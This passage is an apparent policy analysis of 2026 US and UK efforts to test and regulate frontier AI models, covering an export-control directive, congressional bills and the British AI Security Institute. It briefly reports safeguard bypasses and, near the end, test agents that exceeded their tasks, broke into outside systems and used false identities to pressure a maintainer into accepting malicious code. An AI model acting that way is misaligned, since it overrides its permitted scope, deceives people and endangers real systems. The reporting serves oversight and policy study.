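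Then officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards. At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

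Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad. Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

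It is doubtful that these provisions cover a chatbot. Someone abroad who uses Fable sends a question to Anthropic's servers and reads the reply, but never receives the trained network or its source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this as a release of technology is a considerable stretch. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on for the rule that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

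Commerce's best reply would probably be about distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If users can copy much of a model's ability this way, access to the model may amount to a transfer of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this is unconvincing because the export rules treat a comparable case differently. The rule on releases to foreigners in the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department's case is stronger for employees who work directly with the trained network. But the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, and the letter covered foreign nationals from every country.

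No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Two House members from each party had also written to Lutnick. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the statute's process for public notice and whether it had first invited Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily.

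The two sides also disputed the facts. Administration officials said Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. In one case Fable had also written code to demonstrate an attack, but Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could check its claim about other public models, and the government published no technical case.

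CAISI's assessment makes the directive look even stranger. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the original safeguards and an improved version, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, Commerce acted because of a weakness in safeguards that its own testers had rated highly. Anthropic's experience also suggests that voluntary testing gives a developer no legal certainty. The company cooperated before launch and, by one account, received approval, yet the government could still change its mind three days later.

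### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the directive. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list. He reserved the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

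The withdrawal came with conditions. Anthropic had promised to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes Lutnick's warning that the department might restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company should "fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter didn't define a breach or give Anthropic a right to a hearing or an appeal.

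Anthropic published its own, longer list of promises. It offered designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work beside the evaluators and to supply computing power for government tests. The company said these promises partly continued nearly two years of joint testing.

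It is hard to tell how far Anthropic's cooperation is voluntary. Anthropic had given early access before the directive, so its promise alone is not evidence of coercion. It could still lawfully refuse to hand over a future model, but Lutnick could now treat the refusal as a failure to cooperate on future releases and bring back the licence requirement. It is unclear whether he would, since the precise terms of the commitments are secret.

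### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

On 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the first users of Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. It had previewed the model's abilities to the government and limited the launch at the government's request. In its announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, OpenAI called the limited launch a "short-term step" and said it expected wider availability within weeks. According to Axios, it also said the government's reviews were not sustainable.

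Reports differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. OpenAI's announcement said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called them "government-approved partners", and Spencer Fane also refers to approved customers. OpenAI could, in principle, have shared the list and ignored any objections, but it had already restricted its launch at the government's request, so it would probably have taken them seriously.

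The White House has denied that it approves releases. That may be legally correct for GPT-5.6, since no public directive required OpenAI to do anything. The denial is harder to reconcile with the treatment of Mythos 5. The commerce secretary decided which organisations could have that model and kept the power to remove them, under an export-control authority that he claimed was binding.

The episodes of spring and summer 2026 rested on quite different kinds of authority:

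| What the government did | Legal basis | Could the company lawfully refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposed wider access to the first Mythos model | None reported | Yes |
| Tested Fable 5 before its release | Anthropic's consent | Yes |
| Required a licence for foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export-control law, though experts doubted that it applied | No, unless a court set the directive aside |
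| Asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 | None reported | Yes |
| Lifted the controls on Anthropic in return for commitments | Export-control law, with a threat to restore the controls | Yes, but at the risk of a new licence requirement |

### The framework and the autumn

The 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework expired on 1 August. Officials reportedly finished the framework that month without publishing it. It reportedly covers only closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. It would therefore exempt models that anyone can download, even though a developer can't recall those after release. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't see what happens to a company that declines, which makes it hard to judge how voluntary the framework is in practice.

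Relations with Anthropic had improved by then. On 2 September Lutnick said the administration trusted the company, explaining, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." The remark, in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), is decent evidence that the administration's goodwill depended on compliance, though Lutnick could have meant the specific security fixes rather than general obedience.

The Pentagon had put a different kind of pressure on Anthropic earlier in the year by labelling it a supply-chain risk. In late August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI, Fortune (2026) reported. The ruling didn't concern export controls or model testing, and observers expected the government to fight it. But it suggests that developers have some legal protection from retaliation if they can wait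 about six months for a judgment.

In late September the heads of AI companies reportedly signed an agreement on AI safety with President Trump. The signatures alone would not move the arrangement beyond level 2, because a president and company executives can't create a statutory duty by agreement.

### Did cooperation become compulsion?

The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented Legion in its lawsuit, argues that the directive made the voluntary framework "coercive in practice". The firm had a professional interest in that reading, but much of it holds up, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it ignored the letter and its most capable public model was unavailable for 18 days.

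Lutnick did rely on a statute, though it is unsettled whether that statute covers what he did. If it does, the government had a version of level 5 authority before it had level 4. It could stop a company from offering a model to foreigners, which in this case meant the company could not offer it at all, but it could not require the company to submit the model for testing. If the statute doesn't cover what he did, Lutnick got his way mainly because Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate instead of waiting for a court to rule.

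The case that the government compelled OpenAI is weaker. The company agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor, and its executives probably took that into account. But OpenAI had reportedly supported the May draft, which included a plan for trusted partners. It may also have decided on its own that defenders should get a strong hacking model first, as Anthropic had with the original Mythos in April. Evidence that the government threatened to use export controls against GPT-5.6 would make the case much stronger, but none is public.

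The testing agreements don't appear to have caused the directive. Amazon's researchers, not CAISI, found the bypass. The legal power dated from 2018, six years before the first American memorandum, and Lutnick could have used it against a developer that had never let the government test anything. The agreements did help resolve the dispute, because Commerce already had people who knew how to attack Anthropic's safeguards and could examine the repair. Without the agreements, the models might have stayed offline longer.

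The testing agreements probably contributed more to the GPT-5.6 restriction. OpenAI had been giving the government early access for almost two years, so both sides had contacts and a routine for previewing a model. That made it easier for officials to ask for something new. But the hacking ability of the latest models more likely prompted the request. A government worried about bank security would have called OpenAI even without existing contacts there.

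So far the disruption has done more than routine testing to produce explicit demands for law. On 12 June, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When it got its models back, it again called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. Years of voluntary testing had given Anthropic reason to think officials could run such a process competently. After the directive, it also had a commercial reason to want one, because a company that might suddenly lose its main product can benefit from rules that also bind the government.

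## Bills in the US Congress to put testing into law

By the summer of 2026, senators as well as Anthropic were asking for a statute. In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators argued that the executive order's voluntary review left many questions open, and that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework". By then, members of Congress had drafted or introduced bills at levels 3, 4 and 5 of the scale. The only bill that had cleared a committee would keep testing voluntary. The most detailed binding bill would mostly send private auditors, rather than government testers, into the companies. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support.

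### A permanent center that developers could still refuse

The House Science Committee unanimously approved the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 25 June. The bill would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. It belongs at level 3 because it would give the center no regulatory or enforcement power.

Much of the bill resembles what CAISI was already doing. The director would set up a process for "voluntary agreements" with developers, covering classified and unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A developer would hand over only what it had agreed to, on the agreed date, and would face no penalty for refusing.

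The bill would make the center somewhat more secure and authorise $20 million a year for it, twice its maximum for 2026, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Publishing evaluations would be optional, so an administration could still keep CAISI's reports secret.

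One clause would make it harder for testing to lead to regulation. It would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information a developer gave the center to regulate the activity that information concerned. This makes sense because companies will probably share more if officials can't use the information against them. But if a voluntary test showed that a model could help someone build a weapon, a regulator might have to get the same evidence some other way before acting. The testers' skills would still be useful under a compulsory regime, but regulators might be unable to use their earlier findings about particular models.

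The bill also lets the commerce secretary study whether the center needs more authority. The study is optional and has no deadline, so the bill sets no timetable for deciding whether to make testing compulsory. The center's legal mandate would expire five years after enactment. Congress could then revisit the question or let the center lapse.

A Senate bill from earlier in 2026, S. 3952, would also put the center into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. The text of S. 5616, a bill in the previous Congress, proposed a much stronger measure: an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. That bill lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

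### Duties owed to private auditors

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June, days after Trump signed the executive order. It would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) adds that outside auditors would examine the companies twice a year and that violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

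This draft would have moved CAISI from testing models under voluntary agreements to supervising a compulsory system. CAISI would have licensed the auditors and received developers' accident reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft also included an older bipartisan bill to write the center into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

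IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, traces the audits themselves to a bill that the Illinois legislature had just passed. Obernolte and Trahan thus seem to have drawn their main duty on developers from state legislation. That is evidence against a simple version of the preparation view, in which legislators make an existing voluntary practice binding.

The two introduced a revised bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. It doesn't mention CAISI. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license the auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. The under secretary could still use CAISI's staff or methods, but would not have to.

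The bill has three tiers of developer, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Who is covered | Main duties | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, including the results of its risk assessments; report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department | At or before release; within 72 hours of learning of an incident |
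| Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; let an outside auditor check compliance; register with the department | From one year after enactment, with yearly audits |
| Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed verification organisation and give it access on request | From one year after the department licenses the first organisation able to take on the work, with reports at least every six months |

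Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day of a violation would count separately. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in could sue to collect the penalties.

As written, the access rule requires the largest developers to give the verification organisation access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, and to anything else it reasonably needs. A developer may impose security measures, but these must be "narrowly tailored", whereas under the memoranda the developer alone decides how much protection its secrets need. The organisation must describe any serious limit on its access in its report, which goes to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time so that the developer can't edit it first.

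This puts the bill at level 4, although it doesn't require developers to submit new models for pre-release testing of the kind CAISI does. The verification organisation judges whether a company's overall risk management is adequate, and the company could launch a model between two of the organisation's reports. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including after a big change to a model, but would need to know enough to ask for one.

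The bill would let the under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not cover those models, and only Congress could extend it to them.

Another difficulty is that licensed verification organisations don't exist yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that a private market for this work will take time to develop, so the government should do the checking first and hand it over gradually. The bill's sponsors seem to share some of this concern. They delay the duty until an organisation is ready, and they ask Congress's audit office to report every year on whether there are enough organisations and whether they are independent enough. But the FRONTIER Act leaves out the government's testers,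 who have completed more than 40 evaluations and would be an obvious choice to fill the gap.

### Powers to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act also reaches level 5. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model after finding that it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The order could cover development and use inside the company as well as release. Unlike a drugmaker, a developer could release its product without prior approval, and the secretary would have to justify stopping it.

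The procedure has several steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, which lapses after 45 days at most.
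3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

These clauses bring to mind the directive that took Anthropic's models offline in June. Lutnick's letters gave the company no right to a hearing, whereas the bill provides one and requires each order to state the conditions for lifting it. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed any other way.

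The protection might still have helped Anthropic less than it appears to. Lutnick's stated concern in June was that the models might reach foreign military-intelligence users, and a future secretary could argue that this is a different ground and that export law still applies. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A provisional order could keep a model offline for more than twice the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline.

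Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a simpler bill on the same day. Developers of the most powerful models would have to be able to shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in emergencies such as a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. The reported terms don't require developers to submit models for testing, so the department might have to rely on other agencies or the developer to learn that something had gone wrong.

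In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge a decision in federal court, and would have a general duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, and the bill's text was not public in mid-September. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz later spoke of a role for "independent judges".

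### How legislators used the July break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems during tests that AI companies were running, and within days legislators were citing this as a reason to act. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said in a press release from Representative Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office, links the "kill switch" bill to the same events in its headline. According to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed in August for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models.

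The break-ins probably sped up these bills more than they inspired them. Obernolte and Trahan had already published a draft in early June that required developers to plan for models that circumvent oversight. But the break-ins gave both parties a concrete example, and Houchin's statement suggests it helped persuade people who disliked regulation in general.

They also exposed a limit of testing before release, because these agents did their damage while the companies were still testing them. A law that only made CAISI's tests compulsory before release might not have prevented that damage. The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem more directly. Its audits and emergency orders cover a company's internal use of its models, and developers in the top two size tiers would report to the government every three months on the risks of that use.

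### Voluntary testing as an argument for and against a law

Some senators reasoned as the preparation view predicts. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess risks such as loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call he was glad the administration was doing some of this informally, but wanted to "firm it up so we know that it's going to be done". This is a clear statement that informal testing can lead to a legal programme. But the bill would give the work to a different department from CAISI's, so CAISI's experience would carry over only if its people or methods did.

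Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, wanted the industry to work out its own rules first and thought Congress "could codify some of them". House Speaker Mike Johnson, by contrast, said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," and added that they didn't need the government to tell them to slow down. His remarks only partly support the replacement view, because he was defending self-regulation in general and not the testing agreements in particular.

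President Trump gave another reason for doing nothing when he called the fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". The June directive gave that claim some basis. A president who can already get what he wants from developers through export controls and private pressure has little to gain from a statute that would require written findings and hearings.

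On 16 September, 20 organisations and several individuals criticised the voluntary approach in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. They called the companies' recent transparency commitments a step forward, but said these reached "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. Their strongest evidence was the summer's incidents, which happened while several leading companies had testing agreements in force. The incidents show that the agreements were insufficient, but not that the proposed audits would have prevented the break-ins.

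Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, co-sponsored S. 3952, which provided for voluntary standards. Within a year, on 7 October, she published a much more demanding framework, under which NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and private testers would then test those models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide who would give biological and nuclear weapons tests to national security experts, and tests for deception or escape to outside specialists. The framework would be level 4. It contains no legislative text, and the aide said that enforcement, which might include civil or criminal penalties, was still to be negotiated. Roll Call links Cantwell's change of position to the sharp rise in safety concerns over the preceding months. NIST is central to both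 plans, so the existing institution may have influenced what she proposed even if events prompted the proposal.

### What developers want

OpenAI's plan comes closer than the FRONTIER Act to turning the testing agreements into law. The company published a blueprint for a federal framework in early June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, analyses it provision by provision. Developers would have to let CAISI evaluate their most capable models before release (level 4), but CAISI could not block a release (level 5). This would suit OpenAI fairly well, since it already submits its models and would keep control of its launch dates, while competitors would lose the option of refusing. Still, a legal duty to submit models would fix the most obvious weakness of the memoranda, which is that developers can refuse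 testing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside the laboratories. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would let the government block risky training and would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would go beyond what level 5 requires, because officials could step in before there was a finished model to test.

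David Sacks, who had helped to stop the May draft of the executive order, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, often by burdening their smaller rivals. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic has helped to shape the tests and already has staff, documents and working relationships that a newcomer would have to build. It applies less well to the FRONTIER Act, whose heaviest duties begin only at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, so they would fall on the biggest companies and spare most of their challengers. Representative Obernolte's office presents this as a way of protecting smaller firms in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

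Google's view of compulsory testing is less clear. Axios also reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had backed a call by Amodei in September to slow AI development. That doesn't commit Google to supporting compulsory outside tests.

The administration's voluntary framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the FRONTIER Act would cover those that met its thresholds. Publishing a model for download would count as a change that may require a new public report. An emergency order would be awkward to apply after that, because it would bind the developer and people who knowingly act together with it, but not unconnected people who had already downloaded the model. A cautious regulator would therefore want to act before the release, but the bill doesn't require a test at that point. Cantwell's framework requires the standards to address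 open models but doesn't specify how.

### The trade over state laws

The House bills are based on a bargain in which developers accept federal duties and Congress overrides some state AI laws. Companies want to avoid a different set of rules in every state. Many safety groups want federal duties but fear that a weak federal law will replace stronger state ones, or stop states from reacting to new dangers.

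The June draft offered developers a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would have suspended the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would be a "generational mistake". Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft disastrous. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought the override made it harmful on balance as written.

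The sponsors narrowed the bill's override of state law in July. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. The change won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. The sponsors chose which endorsements to publish, so the published ones are a poor guide to overall opinion.

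The new override is broader in one respect, because the introduced text has no three-year limit or other expiry date. Roll Call was still describing the measure as a three-year override in September. The bill would also bar states from requiring developers to give anyone access to a model for a catastrophic-risk evaluation, or to get approval before releasing a model. If Congress passed it, states could no longer create their own level 4 or level 5 powers in this area.

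The timing also favours developers. As drafted, the override would apply as soon as the bill became law, while the federal framework and audit duties would start a year later and the verification duty later still. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the override is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The override might not suspend those laws at once, because the bill's text refers to "new" obligations and a court might decide that existing ones don't count. If it did suspend them at once, some developers would face lighter rules for a year or more.

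The FRONTIER Act would replace the state duties with federal ones, which are demanding for the largest companies, so it would still not replace law with voluntary testing. A bill that combined the same override with the Science Committee's voluntary center would be a much better example of such a replacement.

### What the November elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

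Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, where she could turn her framework into a bill and schedule votes on it. She was not part of the negotiations between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, and she has said she opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. The new House majority may be more flexible. In September, its leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI.

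The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Even if no bill passes, a committee could subpoena the testing memoranda, CAISI's unpublished reports or the secret framework. After the elections, the news outlet Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

To pass a bill over the president's veto, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses, and so a large number of Republicans. They therefore still have reason to offer an override of state laws in exchange for a testing requirement. Cruz has said that a federal standard must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and Bullock notes that before Mythos the White House's involvement in AI safety consisted mainly of trying to override those laws. Democrats can now write the first draft and ask for more in return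 for an override, perhaps a compulsory government test or a later start date. They probably can't get this president to accept a testing requirement without offering something on state laws.

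## British early access and its suspension in 2026

Congress can legislate for companies in its own country, but Britain's position is more awkward. AISI is the better funded of the two institutes, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has an American parent. For almost three years, the three companies voluntarily gave AISI access to more and more of their models. In September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

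### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later told The Star that they had said AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them.

That November, Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, with a session on testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists leaders from ten countries and the European Union, as well as nearly all the companies then building frontier models in the West: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China was invited to the summit but is not listed in the statement.

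The participants agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. In its press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. Governments accepted a role in seeing that outside testing took place. They also hoped to invest in their own testers, share results with one another where relevant and eventually develop common standards.

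The agreement set out aims, and UKTN (2023) reported that day that it was unclear whether it bound anyone. Sunak said the companies had granted Britain "privileged access" and that the new institute would be ready to assess the next models before their release in 2024. This was only level 1 on the scale, though a listener could easily have thought it was higher.

The UK government set up AISI inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where it is now a directorate. Its founding paper gave two reasons for having a government tester. Most evaluations took place inside the companies, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also needed secret knowledge about weapons or national security that only governments hold. Neither reason depends on a power to compel, and the government did not ask Parliament for one. The paper instead proposed channels for sharing information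 "on a voluntary basis".

### The slow start in 2024

The access Sunak had announced took months to arrive. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers were pressing AISI to explain what its tests involved, how long they would take and what would happen if testers found a problem. In April, Politico's sources said that OpenAI and Meta had not let AISI test their forthcoming models, and that Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without a British test first. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to early access.

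The companies gave different answers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to implement, and that Anthropic was working with AISI on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies could not go through a separate procedure in every country. He said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

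Clark's difficulty was real but solvable. Developers usually want to launch a model soon after finishing it, and testers need a nearly finished model. Even so, by June AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and by the end of the year it had tested two more models jointly with the Americans. The Sonnet test came seven months after Bletchley, which seems a reasonable time for a new institute to hire staff, write tests and agree on security arrangements.

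Clegg's objection was harder to answer. If testing is voluntary, a company can choose its tester, and it has good reason to favour the government with the most power over it. For nearly every company at Bletchley, that is the US government. This was a minor issue in 2024 because the American and British institutes worked together and shared results.

### How access grew

Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the House of Lords in November 2025 that AISI had tested at least 30 models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). The count doesn't separate tests before release from tests afterwards.

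In January 2026 the government was asked in a written parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 8 July, however, he told Parliament that AISI was getting pre-release access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports.

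Those three companies make many of the strongest models, so this access was substantial. But xAI and Meta also took part in the Bletchley session, and neither is on Narayan's list. They may have refused, AISI may not have asked, or the minister may have left them out. It is difficult to tell which, because the system is voluntary and has no public register. A company that stops cooperating may face few consequences if nobody outside government finds out.

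AISI's findings have been useful to others besides the developers. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) summarises AISI's first trends report, from December 2025. The report found that models had far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, and had improved rapidly at both attacking and defending computer systems. They were also getting better at the skills needed to evade human control. AISI's testers could still break the safeguards of every model they tried, although it took them 40 times longer than it once had. This increase is decent evidence that safeguards improved during the testing period, but it is unclear how much AISI's advice contributed, since the companies were also working on the problem.

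OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their safeguards in direct response to AISI breaking them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but that claim comes from the annual report of AISI's own department and isn't an independent count.

The institute's methods have spread further than its access to models. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the free software it wrote for running evaluations. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. AISI has also drawn skilled researchers into government at salaries below private-sector pay, and some now work near the top of government. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on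 AI.

Early access to Mythos also brought Britain some diplomatic influence. After AISI tested the model in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she planned to cooperate on AI security with France, Germany, Canada and others, and to publish guidance in July 2026 on evaluating models.

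This is the best British evidence that voluntary testing prepares the way for law. A future regulator could hire from AISI, use Inspect and start with years of experience in attacking safeguards. These resources would remain if a developer stopped cooperating, but the tests would go out of date, and AISI's staff would have less reason to stay if they could no longer work on the newest models.

### The tests of July 2026

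AISI also learned that its own tests could cause problems. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a set of hacking exercises. AISI counted 19 actions it had not authorised, 17 of them by Mythos 5, across 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%). Some agents went beyond their tasks and interacted with real people and systems.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

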